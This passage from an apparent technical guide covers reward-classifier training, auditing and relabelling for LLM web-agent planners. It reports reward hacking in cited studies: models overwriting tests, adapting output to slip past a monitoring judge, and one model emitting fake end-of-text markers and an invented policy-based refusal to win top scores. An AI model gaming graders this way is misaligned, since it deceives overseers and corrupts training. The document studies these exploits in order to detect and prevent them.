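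Adding more demonstrations didn't help. Yang and colleagues trained another planner on 1,900 demonstrations, again for three passes. It started reinforcement learning from a fairly strong position, but its improvement soon levelled off. It finished below the planner given 412 but above the one with no warm start.

Yang and colleagues suggest that heavier imitation may leave the planner less able to change, or entrench habits that reinforcement learning has trouble improving. One possible cause is a loss of variety. Imitation makes the demonstrated actions more probable, so a planner trained heavily on them may make five nearly identical attempts at the jacket task. Those attempts tend to succeed or fail together, which leaves GRPO no differences in reward to learn from. They don't report how varied the attempts were, so this explanation is a guess.

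The larger set also covered a broader range of tasks and was selected less strictly, so its extra demonstrations may have been worse. In that case, 1,900 carefully chosen demonstrations might have done better than 412. They used 912 for their 8-billion-parameter planner, so 412 wasn't a fixed optimum even in their own work.

There is better evidence that imitation can't replace reinforcement learning. The finished 4-billion-parameter planner beat the 62.3% average of the model that supplied its demonstrations. Yang and colleagues also tried continuing from the warm start by imitation alone, training the planner on its own successful attempts as it produced them. Its success rate on Online-Mind2Web, excluding tasks cut short by a website or browser fault, fell below 30%, while the GRPO run's rose above 50%. Imitating successes makes failed actions less likely only by making other actions more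 likely, whereas GRPO also directly lowers the probability of actions in failed attempts. The imitation run also lacked the rule that discards groups with identical rewards, so the two runs differed in more than the training objective.

Because a judge chose these demonstrations, the planner can learn mistakes that the judge misses before any classifier exists. If the judge accepts wrong-size orders, some demonstrations may teach the planner to place such orders. A set of 412 demonstrations is small enough for people to check in full, which is another reason to keep the warm start small.

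### Short attempts before long ones

Yang and colleagues also raised the limit on attempt length during training, from 15 steps for the first 90 rounds to 30 steps for the next 50. An attempt that reached the limit without finishing got no reward. The table compares this schedule with runs that kept one limit throughout. All runs began from the same warm start.

| Step limit in training | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop | Average |
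|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15, then 30 | 74.1% | 67.0% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| 30 only | 66.7% | 65.4% | 63.3% | 65.1% |
| 15 only | 70.1% | 65.0% | 63.3% | 66.1% |
| 10 only | 70.6% | 60.7% | 57.3% | 62.9% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the shorter step limit stabilizes early exploration and the longer one then teaches the planner to handle longer tasks. The first claim is plausible, because an untrained planner with 30 steps can spend many of them repeating unproductive actions. A limit of 10 steps seems too short for the two harder benchmarks.

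The evidence for the second half is weaker. The staged schedule beat both the 15-step and 30-step runs by only one task out of 150 on DeepShop, and by five or six out of 300 on Online-Mind2Web. Most of its advantage came from WebVoyager, whose tasks need the fewest steps. The 235-billion-parameter model averaged 8.0 steps there, against 11.5 on Online-Mind2Web and 14.2 on DeepShop. If practice with long attempts were the cause, the gain should have been largest on DeepShop. The staged run's 50 additional rounds may also have helped, since Yang and colleagues don't say how many rounds the single-limit runs had. Starting with shorter attempts is still sensible because 30-step attempts are much slower to run.

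Yang and colleagues used a prompted judge, but a developer using a reward classifier should treat the change in step limit as a separate boundary between training stages. A classifier trained on records of up to 15 steps will start receiving records of up to 30, and reward models tend to be less accurate on long records. The developer should therefore label some 30-step attempts and repeat the classifier's tests before training continues.

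### Phases in WebRL and MiRA

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WebRL*, trained web agents with a curriculum that changed as the agent improved. *WebRL* was designed for three problems: a shortage of training tasks, sparse feedback, and drift in the planner's behaviour during training. Its agents generate new tasks from their earlier attempts, and a trained success model supplies the feedback. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reuses that success model in a newer method called MiRA and describes the phases in detail. Each one runs as follows:

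1. The current planner attempts a set of tasks, and the success model divides the attempts into successes and failures.
2. The successes go into a store that carries over from phase to phase, and the instructions of the failed tasks go onto a list.
3. The developer selects past successes from the store and adds them to all the new attempts.
4. One pass of reinforcement learning over this data updates the planner and its two critics, one predicting final success and the other predicting progress through subgoals.
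5. A language model searches a pool of 1,573 tasks for ones similar to the failures. Where the pool has too few, as with map tasks, it writes variations on the failed tasks. These tasks start the next phase.

The selection in step 3 uses *perplexity*, which measures how surprising the current planner finds a recorded attempt. If the planner gives the attempt's $n$ tokens the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, then

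$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\Big)$$

MiRA keeps successful attempts with a perplexity between 1/0.9 and 1/0.5, about 1.1 to 2. This means the geometric mean of the probabilities the planner gives their tokens is between 0.5 and 0.9. The upper perplexity limit removes attempts that no longer resemble anything the planner would do, and the lower one presumably removes those it has already learned.

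In each phase, MiRA updates the planner and both critics and uses new tasks and attempts, but it keeps the same success model and the same Gemini model for checking subgoals. If the success model wrongly accepts an attempt, that attempt enters the store and can be reused as a good example in later phases.

The results suggest that this happened to some extent. On 165 web tasks, MiRA raised the success rate of a 12-billion-parameter Gemma planner from 30.9% to 43.0% over six phases. The share of attempts in which the planner got stuck fell from about 33% to 21%, but the share in which it stopped with a wrong answer rose to about 31%. The paper attributes the rise partly to the rewards for finishing, and partly to an automatic rater that often accepts an attempt for reaching the right page without checking the details of the answer. Further phases with the same rater would probably not reduce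 these wrong answers, but a refresh with labels from a judge that checks the answer might.

Most of MiRA's gain seems to come from its subgoal rewards rather than from the phases alone, since WebRL's method raised the same Gemma planner's score only from 30.9% to 35.1%, a difference of seven tasks. WebRL's released 8-billion-parameter Llama agent improved much more over its starting point, scoring 38.8% compared with 20.6% for imitation alone. GPT-4-Turbo scored 17.6% on the same tasks, which made WebRL's result notable in 2024.

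MiRA also shows what can happen when a planner relies on a critic that isn't ready. The progress critic had learned from attempts at 1,237 tasks before the phases began, but the value critic started with an untrained output layer. In one test, the planner learned only from the value critic's step-by-step predictions, without the usual correction from final results. Its success rate fell from about 31% to about 25% in the early phases, then recovered to just over 37% by the sixth phase as the critic improved, well below the full method's 43.0%. A frozen reward classifier can't learn from correct rewards later, as a poor value critic can, which is a good reason to insist on its tests before planner training begins.

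### The order of planner, executor and critic

When the planner and executor are separate models, the executor should usually be trained first, because a label on a written plan records whether the plan worked with a particular executor. Suppose the executor can't operate a shop's size menu. Plans that use the menu fail, and the classifier learns to score them low. If the developer then fixes the executor, those plans work but still score low, so training keeps pushing the planner away from them.

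The reward classifier comes next and the planner last. Han and colleagues kept both the executor and the reward model fixed while they trained their planner. A developer can improve the executor between rounds, then run the stored plans through it again and relabel them. If one model both plans and acts, as in Yang and colleagues' agent, the developer only has to decide the order of the classifier and the planner.

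*SAGE* (Peng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains four roles together, using one language model with a different prompt for each role. The challenger writes maths and coding problems, the planner writes a plan, the solver follows it, and the critic scores both the problem and the plan. A program checks the final answer. Because the roles share weights, an update meant for one can change the others.

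The critic's scores filter problems and plans, and they also form part of the rewards for the other three roles. A new problem joins the training set only if it scores at least 0.7 and its answer check is valid, and a plan reaches the solver only if it scores at least 0.3. The planner's reward is

$$r_{\text{plan}} = 0.5\,s + 0.5\,r_{\text{format}}$$

where $s$ is the critic's score for the plan and $r_{\text{format}}$ rewards the correct layout. A plan with perfect format that the critic rates 9 out of 10 (0.89 after rescaling) earns 0.94, whether or not the solver then gets the right answer. The program's verdict counts for 60% of the solver's reward but has no direct effect on the planner's. The critic is rewarded only for its format, so no reward teaches it to tell good plans from bad ones.

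This arrangement brought modest gains. Average scores over nine benchmarks rose from 40.4% to 42.0% for a 3-billion-parameter model, from 47.6% to 50.1% for a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 55.7% to 55.9% for a stronger 4-billion-parameter model. When Peng and colleagues turned off the critic's training in the smallest model, its average fell back to 40.4%, mostly because its coding scores dropped. They didn't test turning off the planner's training. The averages include competition sets with as few as 30 problems, so differences of a point or two are uncertain.

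Longer training made the smallest model worse. Its accuracy on validation problems peaked at 69.5% between about steps 100 and 140, then fell to 61.6% by step 240. Over the course of training, the training set grew from 1,136 problems to more than 20,000, with faster growth from around step 120. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model may have specialised too much in its own problems, and that the critic was accepting more of them because the challenger had improved. But the critic may have become more lenient, since every update changed it too. Rescoring the later problems with a frozen copy of the early critic could have helped to distinguish a better challenger from a more lenient critic.

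The main argument for separate models is that the developer can freeze the classifier, test it once and know that any later change in scores comes from the plans. The developer can also restore an earlier planner without losing a better classifier. A shared model needs less memory, and its critic might improve along with the planner, but SAGE offers little evidence that its critic did. Sharing a model is less risky when a program checks the answers, as in SAGE, but separate models are safer when the only labels come from a judge.

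### How long to keep the classifier frozen

A fixed number of training steps is a poor way to set the length of a frozen phase. In Wang's experiments with small planners, the weakest judges were halfway to accepting every wrong answer within about 20 steps. Yang and colleagues' planner was still improving after 80 rounds with an unchanged judge, so a 20-step limit would have been too long for the first planner and far too short for the second.

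The same number of steps can also have different effects within one project. Yang and colleagues varied how many times training reused each batch of attempts. Two passes worked best, and the planner learned more slowly with one. With three, the training reward stayed high, but measured success peaked early and then declined. The attempts were equally recent at the start of each round, but additional passes changed the planner more on each batch.

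A better limit uses the planner's drift from the version that produced the labelled plans. The developer samples $n$ new plans $x_1,\dots,x_n$ from the current planner and compares their probabilities under the two versions:

$$\hat D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{\pi(x_i)}{\pi_{\text{label}}(x_i)}$$

This estimates the KL divergence. If the plans are records of actions, the calculation includes only the tokens the planner wrote, not the website's responses. The reference should stay the same until a refresh, because resetting it after every successful audit would make the drift look small while the planner moved steadily away from the classifier's training data.

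Drift alone isn't evidence of harm. Yang and colleagues' agent became more successful while its number of steps per attempt fell sharply. Reaching the limit should therefore trigger an audit to decide whether to continue, refresh or stop.

The developer can set the first limit in the same way as a target for the KL penalty, from human checks at several distances. Suppose people check 200 plans at each of four points and find these success rates:

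| Drift (nats) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True success | 41% | 48% | 49% | 38% |

Each rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the difference between the rates at 4 and 6 nats is within the noise, but the fall at 8 is probably real. A limit of 4 nats gives up little and leaves some margin. At ten minutes per plan, these checks would take about 133 hours, so most developers would do them once and use smaller audits afterwards.

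The limit may not carry over to the next round, because a refreshed classifier has different errors. A cautious rule is to start each round with a lower limit, raise it after a clean audit and halve it after a bad one. The first audit should come after only a few updates, even if drift is still small, because the planner may already produce some plans that the classifier overrates.

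## Checking a run for exploitation

A planner's average score usually rises during training, whether it is improving at the task or producing more plans that the classifier overrates. To tell which is happening, the developer has to compare the score with evidence that training doesn't optimise, and should do so at regular checkpoints (saved versions of the planner).

### What to log at each checkpoint

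The planner should attempt the same held-out tasks at every checkpoint, so that changes in the log come from the planner.

| Signal | How to measure it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | average classifier score on the new plans | whether the high-scoring plans succeed |
| Gold success | people or programs check a sample of the plans | rare exploits and small changes |
| False-positive rate | share of failed plans that score above a threshold fixed before training | missed successes |
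| Distance from the starting planner | the KL estimate from new plans | whether the change is good or bad |
| Plan length | average length, and the share of plans that reach the limit | exploits of ordinary length |
| Recurring phrases | words and action sequences that are spreading, especially among top-scoring plans | exploits with varied wording |

The threshold might be the score that 90% of successful plans exceeded at the start. It has to stay fixed, because a developer who resets it at each checkpoint so that the top 30% of plans always pass won't notice that failed plans are scoring higher.

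Distance is a weak alarm because, as the survey by Wang and colleagues points out, KL divergence ignores the direction of a change. Suppose convincing failures grow from 2% of a planner's output to 20%, and all other plans keep their relative proportions. The divergence is only

$$0.2\ln\frac{0.20}{0.02} + 0.8\ln\frac{0.80}{0.98} \approx 0.30 \text{ nats}$$

Exploitation can make answers longer or shorter. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to satisfy lists of criteria on medical and scientific questions. Late in their standard science run, every answer reached the length limit, and the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists. In Wang's experiments with frozen judges, the wrong answers that judges accepted were mostly shorter than the ones they rejected.

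OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows how a phrase can spread without affecting the usual metrics. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, but OpenAI investigated only after users complained about the model's manner. It later compared training outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets, a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to the outputs with those words. A developer can run the same comparison on any phrase that is spreading. If plans containing the phrase score higher than other plans for the same task but don't succeed more often, the classifier is probably rewarding the phrase or something that accompanies it.

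Phrases can also show how a planner gets past a judge. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on coding problems with a loophole that let it overwrite the tests. In some runs, a language-model judge penalised suspected exploits. The model added explanations after the code in 5% of exploits without the judge and 29% with it, and printed test cases with labels in 5% without the judge and 21% with it. Each feature was only weakly correlated with the judge's mistakes, so a rising phrase count is a reason to read the plans but doesn't prove exploitation.

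### Real progress, early exploitation and collapse

The table shows four checkpoints from an invented run. The classifier accepts 90% of successful plans throughout, and only its false-positive rate changes.

| Checkpoint | Mean score | Plans accepted | True success | False-positive rate | Accepted plans that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.41 | 38% | 30% | 15% | 28% |
| Real progress | 0.50 | 49% | 45% | 15% | 17% |
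| Early exploitation | 0.62 | 63% | 50% | 35% | 28% |
| Collapse | 0.80 | 84% | 35% | 80% | 62% |

The mean score rises by a similar amount, roughly 0.1 to 0.2, in all three later rows. During early exploitation, true success is still rising, and the failure rate among accepted plans is the same as at the start. That rate is a poor substitute for the false-positive rate because it falls when the planner produces more successes, which can hide a drop in the classifier's reliability.

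The gap between acceptance and true success gives an earlier warning. If the classifier's recall and false-positive rate stay fixed, this gap shrinks as the planner improves, because there are fewer failures to wrongly accept and more successes to wrongly reject. In the table, the gap falls from 7.5 points to just under 4 during real progress, then grows to 12.5 and later 48.5. If the gap widens while true success rises, the classifier's error rates have changed.

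Yang, Guo and colleagues measured this divergence by grading answers every 20 steps with both the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger judge from another company, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much, so they used it only for these checks. On medical questions from outside the training set, the scores it gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's scores climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's scores fell 22 points from their peak. A constant bias in either judge couldn't make one judge's scores fall while the other's rose. They acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors might have changed as the answers did, but the spread of templates makes exploitation the more likely explanation.

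*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) used a more sensitive measure. Every 25 iterations, it measured the share of criteria newly marked as satisfied by the training judge that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a stronger training judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

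A developer can apply this idea by auditing tasks whose plans were rejected at the last checkpoint but are accepted now. In the invented run, acceptance rises by about 14 points during early exploitation, and about 9 of those points come from plans that fail. Failures therefore make up about two thirds of the net increase, compared with 28% of all accepted plans.

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a signal that needs no judge. They put the grading criteria in the model's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less probable those answers were under the same model without the criteria. The difference shrinks as the model learns to answer as if the criteria were always in its prompt. In each of four runs, this signal correlated closely with the panel's score (0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of it. The training judge's score peaked at or near the last checkpoint in every run,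 so it gave no reason to stop early. The signal is easy to try on a planner, but it can't detect failures that the criteria don't cover.

The timing of checks matters because exploitation can start late and then spread quickly. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added known biases to a judge, such as a bonus for self-praise. They dated the start of exploitation to the first step at which both the score gained from the bias and the share of high-scoring answers that used the shortcut passed set thresholds. Exploitation started between steps 68 and 478 in six of the eight combinations of dataset and bias, and did not appear in the other two. In one run, changing the thresholds moved the start anywhere between steps 301 and 443.

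In nearly all the exploited runs, the shortcut's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of the start. A developer checking every 20 or 25 steps would have seen most of that rise, but one checking every 200 steps could have missed it. Shortcuts that often accompanied good answers early in training tended to spread sooner, so a developer can watch those first.

### How many plans to audit

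Suppose people check 200 accepted plans and find that 60 failed. The estimated failure rate among accepted plans is 30%, and its 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.30\times0.70}{200}} \approx 0.064$$

or about 6 points either way.

Comparing two checkpoints takes more plans because both estimates are uncertain. To detect a change from $p_1$ to $p_2$ with 80% power (an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level), each checkpoint needs about

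$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

| Rise in the failure rate | Audited plans at each checkpoint |
|---|---|
| 20% to 25% | about 1,090 |
| 20% to 30% | about 290 |
| 20% to 40% | about 80 |

At ten minutes per plan, the audit in the middle row takes about 97 hours for the two checkpoints. An audit of 50 plans at each checkpoint would detect the same rise only about one time in five, so a small audit that finds no significant change is weak evidence of safety.

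These figures assume independent plans. Ten attempts at the same jacket order tend to fail for the same reason. If the correlation between results on one task is 0.3, then 290 plans drawn ten at a time from 29 tasks carry about as much information as

$$\frac{290}{1+9\times0.3} \approx 78$$

independent plans. It is better to audit one plan per task, and to use the same tasks at both checkpoints.

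Repeated checks also produce false alarms. Ten independent comparisons at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one. A sensible compromise is to run a small audit at every checkpoint and a full one when the small audit or another signal looks bad.

### Sampling by score band

A random sample contains few of the highest-scoring plans, which training reinforces most. The developer can instead divide plans into score bands and audit a fixed number from each. The table shows a hypothetical audit of 200 plans.

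| Score | Share of all plans | Audited | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 50% | 50 | 2 (4%) |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 20% | 50 | 15 (30%) |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 20% | 50 | 40 (80%) |
| Above 0.9 | 10% | 50 | 30 (60%) |

Plans scored above 0.9 succeed less often than plans scored just below, as they would if the critic gave very high scores to some plans that fail. The difference is 20 percentage points with a standard error of about 9, so it's probably real. A random sample of 200 plans would include only about 20 from the top band, and the standard error would be about 13.

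To estimate overall success, the developer has to weight each band by its share of all plans:

$$0.5(0.04)+0.2(0.30)+0.2(0.80)+0.1(0.60) = 0.30$$

Simply adding up the successes gives 87 out of 200, or 43.5%, which is far too high because the audit took too many plans from the top bands.

If the classifier accepts plans that score above 0.7, it accepts 30% of all plans. Accepted plans that failed make up 8% of all plans, and failed plans overall make up 70%, so the false-positive rate is 8/70, or 11%. This rate can't be calculated by auditing only the accepted plans, because the calculation also requires the number of failed plans the classifier rejected.

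It also can't find missed successes. Here another 8% of all plans succeeded but scored below 0.7, so the classifier rejected more than a quarter of the successes. If the planner finds a better way to order jackets and the classifier scores it low, training suppresses the new method while the accepted plans look fine. The bottom band deserves extra checks because it contains about half of all plans. Two successes in 50 are compatible with a true rate of 1% to 14%, or 0.5% to 7% of all plans.

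### The March 2026 study of reasoning judges

Human reviewers are expensive, so a developer may use a stronger model to check the run. The clearest test of this idea is in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the gold-standard judge to score answers to general user requests from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller judges on up to about 164,000 of these scores.

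The smaller judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some predicted the score directly, much like a reward classifier. Others first learned to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning, then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the gold judge's. Each judge supplied the reward for training three chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge graded the trained models' responses to 1,000 held-out requests.

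Every model trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up severely exploiting it. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from the training judge while their gold scores fell. With larger judges, gold scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell. A KL penalty, tried at four strengths, didn't prevent the fall either.

The table compares agreement with the gold judge before training (100 is perfect, 0 is chance) with what happened afterwards.

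| Judge | Agreement | Gold scores during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with criteria written by the gold judge | 89.7 | similar exploitation |
| 8B, reasoning learned without the gold judge's examples | 86.0 | similar exploitation |
| 4B, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | rose to a high level |
| 8B, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | rose to a high level |

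Agreement with the gold judge before training didn't predict the outcome, since the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with it slightly less than the 14-billion-parameter judge did. The length of the reasoning mattered more. Judges trained on reasoning that averaged 43 tokens led to worse exploitation than those that averaged 200, and judges that averaged 982 gave the best results.

Liu, Yu and colleagues read the outputs and found that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had learned to trick the gold judge, whose scores make the last two rows look like real progress. When asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, the model generated a refusal based on a supposed platform policy against writing essays. It then added a line that imitated the end of its response, text that praised the refusal as correct, and an invented policy banning exactly this request. The gold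 judge repeated the invented policy in its reasoning and gave the refusal a 9. The model used this strategy consistently across the 100 or so outputs the researchers inspected.

The judge's prompt already included an instruction to look for answers designed to win a high score. Rewriting the prompt to target this trick didn't help. The gold scores had risen slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then much faster, which suggests the models learned effective strategies around that point.

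The trick also worked on a different judge with a different grading method. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares pairs of answers, the Llama model scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 and close to OpenAI's o3. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. Another Llama model, trained with a judge that compared pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, using fake end-of-text markers, invented requirements and self-praise. The trick doesn't always transfer, since the two Qwen models trained with the single-answer judges scored lower on the benchmark.

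A likely explanation is that the reasoning judges learned the gold judge's weaknesses along with its strengths, so exploiting the small judge also exploited the gold judge. This is consistent with the fact that judges trained without the gold judge's reasoning failed, but it doesn't explain why similar tricks also worked on GPT-4.1.

### What a second model judge can certify

A second judge is more useful for detecting exploitation than for ruling it out. If it rates the plans lower while the classifier's scores rise, the developer has good reason to stop. If both ratings rise, the planner may have improved, or it may have found plans that both the judge and the classifier overrate. Liu, Yu and colleagues' results show that such shared errors are a realistic possibility even when the second judge is much larger and comes from another company.

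The fault can lie in the judge's instructions as well as in the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a medical model trained with their stronger judge to the original model. Three frontier models that used the grading criteria preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the criteria, the same kind of judges preferred the original on 78.4%, because the trained model's answers were more complete but longer and less accurate. A second judge should therefore sometimes receive only the customer's request, not the first judge's checklist.

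General benchmarks are not a reliable way to detect exploitation either. In one of Wang, Hao and colleagues' exploited runs, the model's score on a test of instruction following fell to 23.7%, compared with 33.3% for training without the added bias. But its Arena-Hard score was 10.5, slightly higher than the original model's 10.3.

The reward also has to exclude the second judge's output. When Wong and colleagues added a judge's penalty to training, most runs still ended in exploitation.

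A program check works best for facts that the planner's text can't change, such as the size and price in a test shop's order database. People need to check the run when success depends on judgment, when no program can check the result, or when the score and the second judge's rating improve together after a sudden jump. They should see the order record as well as the planner's account of it. If a trick appears in 3% of plans, a random sample of 100 has about a 95% chance of including at least one example, since $1-0.97^{100}\approx0.95$. The reader still has to recognise the trick, which can be easier when comparing several plans for the same task side by side.

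### Continue, go back or relabel

The right fix depends on whether the classifier or the judge made the mistake. The developer should have the judge label each failed plan that the classifier accepted. If the judge rejects the plan, new labels from that judge can correct the classifier. If the judge accepts it, the judge needs better evidence or instructions before its labels can help.

Once a planner has clearly exploited the reward, fixing the reward and continuing training from the latest checkpoint is risky. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) studied coding models trained on flawed tests. Before the models regularly exploited the tests, they learned to predict which wrong programs the tests would accept. They kept this ability when a correct reward suppressed the open exploitation. An earlier checkpoint is less likely to have the ability,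 but it appeared early enough that going back a few steps may not be sufficient.

The developer should choose the checkpoint by gold success and then audit it again on new tasks. If five checkpoints all have a true success rate near 30% and each is audited on 200 plans, the highest measured rate will exceed the true rate by nearly 4 percentage points on average.

| What the checks show | Decision |
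|---|---|
| Gold success is rising and the false-positive rate is steady | Continue |
| The false-positive rate seems higher, but the audit is too small to be sure | Pause and audit more plans |
| Gold success is rising, but the false-positive rate is clearly higher | Stop, relabel recent plans and retrain the classifier before training further |
| Gold success is falling while the score rises | Stop, return to the best earlier checkpoint and relabel |
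| The score and the second judge both jump, or top-scoring plans share a template | Pause until people have read a sample; if they find a trick, return to a checkpoint from before it spread |
| The judge accepts the same failures as the classifier | Stop, correct the judge, then relabel old and new plans |
| Many rejected plans turn out to be successful | Pause and relabel plans from the low score bands |
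| Gold success and the score are both falling | Return to an earlier checkpoint and look for a fault in the training settings |

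## Relabelling new plans and retraining in rounds

When an audit finds that the classifier overrates the planner's newer plans, the developer can *refresh* the classifier by labelling some of the current planner's plans (*on-policy plans*), adding them to the training data and retraining.

A short training run may not need a round of relabelling and retraining. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained for 100 steps with a judge's calibrated probabilities as rewards. Throughout the run, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the model's true accuracy as measured against the answer key, so on average the judge never overrated the model's answers.

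### The steps of one refresh

1. Run the current planner several times on each training task. Save each plan with its score and its token probabilities, and leave out the tasks reserved for tests.
2. Choose which plans to label, some at random and some because the classifier is likely to have overrated them.
3. Have the judge label them, and have people check a sample, especially high-scoring plans that the judge accepted.
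4. Add the new labels to the old ones. If the judge's prompt or evidence has changed, relabel the old plans too, so that similar plans don't carry conflicting labels.
5. Retrain the classifier on the combined data, starting from the same pretrained model as the first time.
6. Test it on old plans, on new plans from held-out tasks, and on plans from a short trial run in which a planner trains against the new classifier.
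7. Decide whether the planner continues from its current state, returns to a checkpoint or restarts from the warm start.

The test should include old plans because a planner that reverts to an earlier version will produce similar plans again. If retraining lowers the false-positive rate on new plans but raises it on old ones, it has only shifted errors between the two groups.

### What it costs to find the exploits

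Suppose the classifier needs 20 examples of a convincing failure before it can recognise that kind of plan. In the earlier jacket example, convincing failures make up 2% of the planner's output before training, so finding 20 requires labelling about 1,000 random plans on average. (A 95% chance of finding at least 20 requires about 1,400.) Once training has raised their share to 45%, finding 20 takes about 45 labels on average. At ten minutes per human check, the average labelling time falls from 167 hours to 7.5.

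Waiting for the exploit to spread is a bad way to reduce labelling, though, because plans get worse in the meantime. When convincing failures made up 10% of output, true success was still 90%, and finding 20 of them would have taken about 200 labels. By the time their share reached 45%, true success had fallen to 55%.

Choosing plans by score can also reduce the number of labels needed. In the original planner's output, 32% of plans score 0.90 or more, and one in sixteen of those is a convincing failure. Finding 20 convincing failures would take about 320 labels if the developer labelled plans in that group at random. It would take only 20 if they worked down from the highest score, because this invented classifier scores every convincing failure above every sound plan. Real scores overlap, so the actual number would probably be between the two. The developer would still have to run about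 1,000 plans to find 20 convincing failures.

### Four ways to choose plans

| Rule | Plans it picks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random | a fair sample of current output | finds few rare exploits |
| Highest score | those the classifier rates as near-certain successes | misses successes that score low |
| Disagreement | those on which several classifiers differ most | misses errors that the classifiers share |
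| Largest change | those that have become much more probable since the last round | also spends labels on real improvements |

Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) used the highest-score rule in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, where they trained robot arms from camera images with a success classifier as the reward. Their method, reinforcement learning with active queries (RAQ), pauses at fixed intervals and picks the state with the highest predicted success among those the robot has visited since the last query. A person labels that state as a success or a failure, and the classifier trains on the label. Exploits should appear among the highest-scoring states, because the robot is trying to reach those states and a low-scoring state can't be a false positive. Singh and colleagues say that this worked better than asking about the states the classifier was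 least sure of, but they give no figures for the comparison.

On a real robot, each task began with 80 images of success, and a run used 25 to 75 queries. The table gives success rates over ten trials. VICE is the earlier method that adds states the robot visited to the classifier's training data as failures.

| Task | Queries | Fixed classifier | RAQ | VICE | VICE with RAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
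| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 75 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

A few dozen well-chosen labels produced successes on two tasks where the fixed classifier had failed completely. On the bookshelf task, the labels didn't help without VICE's extra negatives, so labelling the top-scoring states wasn't always enough to teach the classifier to recognize failure. The 60% figures are also imprecise because they are based on ten trials.

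Labelling only the top-scoring plans can also miss those in which the agent recovers from a mistake. *Which Rewards Matter?* (Chaudhari, 2025) studied which samples to label on a limited budget, and found that the most useful rewards were those that guide an agent along the best paths and those that help it recover after a mistake. A shopping agent might put a size L in the cart, notice the error and change it to an M. If the classifier wrongly scores that attempt low, a developer who labels only high-scoring plans won't discover the classifier's mistake.

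Disagreement works only when the classifiers make different mistakes. If they all give a wrong-size order a score of 0.95, it goes to the bottom of the list because they agree.

To apply the largest-change rule, the developer can compare a plan's probability under the current planner with its probability under the version that produced the last labelled batch. When convincing failures have grown from 2% to 45% of output, each is about 22 times as probable as before, while sound plans, which have grown from 30% to 55%, are only 1.8 times as probable. The drift estimate already uses these probabilities, so the rule adds almost no computation. The developer should compare plans of similar length, since small changes in probability add up over many tokens. No study seems to have tested this rule or compared all four rules.

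A developer can also make exploits common on purpose. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) studies learned simulators, which planners exploit in a similar way. Its method searches for policies that expose a simulator's largest errors and collects real data where those policies go. On control tasks, this reduced the simulator's prediction error in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. A developer could do the equivalent for a reward classifier by training a disposable copy of the planner hard against it and labelling the copy's plans. This would make exploits easy to find without teaching them to the real planner.

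It seems safest to mix rules for choosing which plans to label. With 400 labels, the developer might choose 200 plans at random and 200 by high score, with a limit per task so that copies of one trick don't use up the labels. The even split is a guess. The random half also gives a fair estimate of the classifier's error rates and calibration, which the high-scoring half can't do without reweighting.

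### Four rounds against a gold reward model

The most detailed study of repeated refreshes, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), is about chat models. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The study replaced human labellers with a 7-billion-parameter reward model and treated its ratings as the truth, much as Gao, Schulman and Hilton had done. The chat model had 410 million parameters, and the learned reward models had 70 or 160 million.

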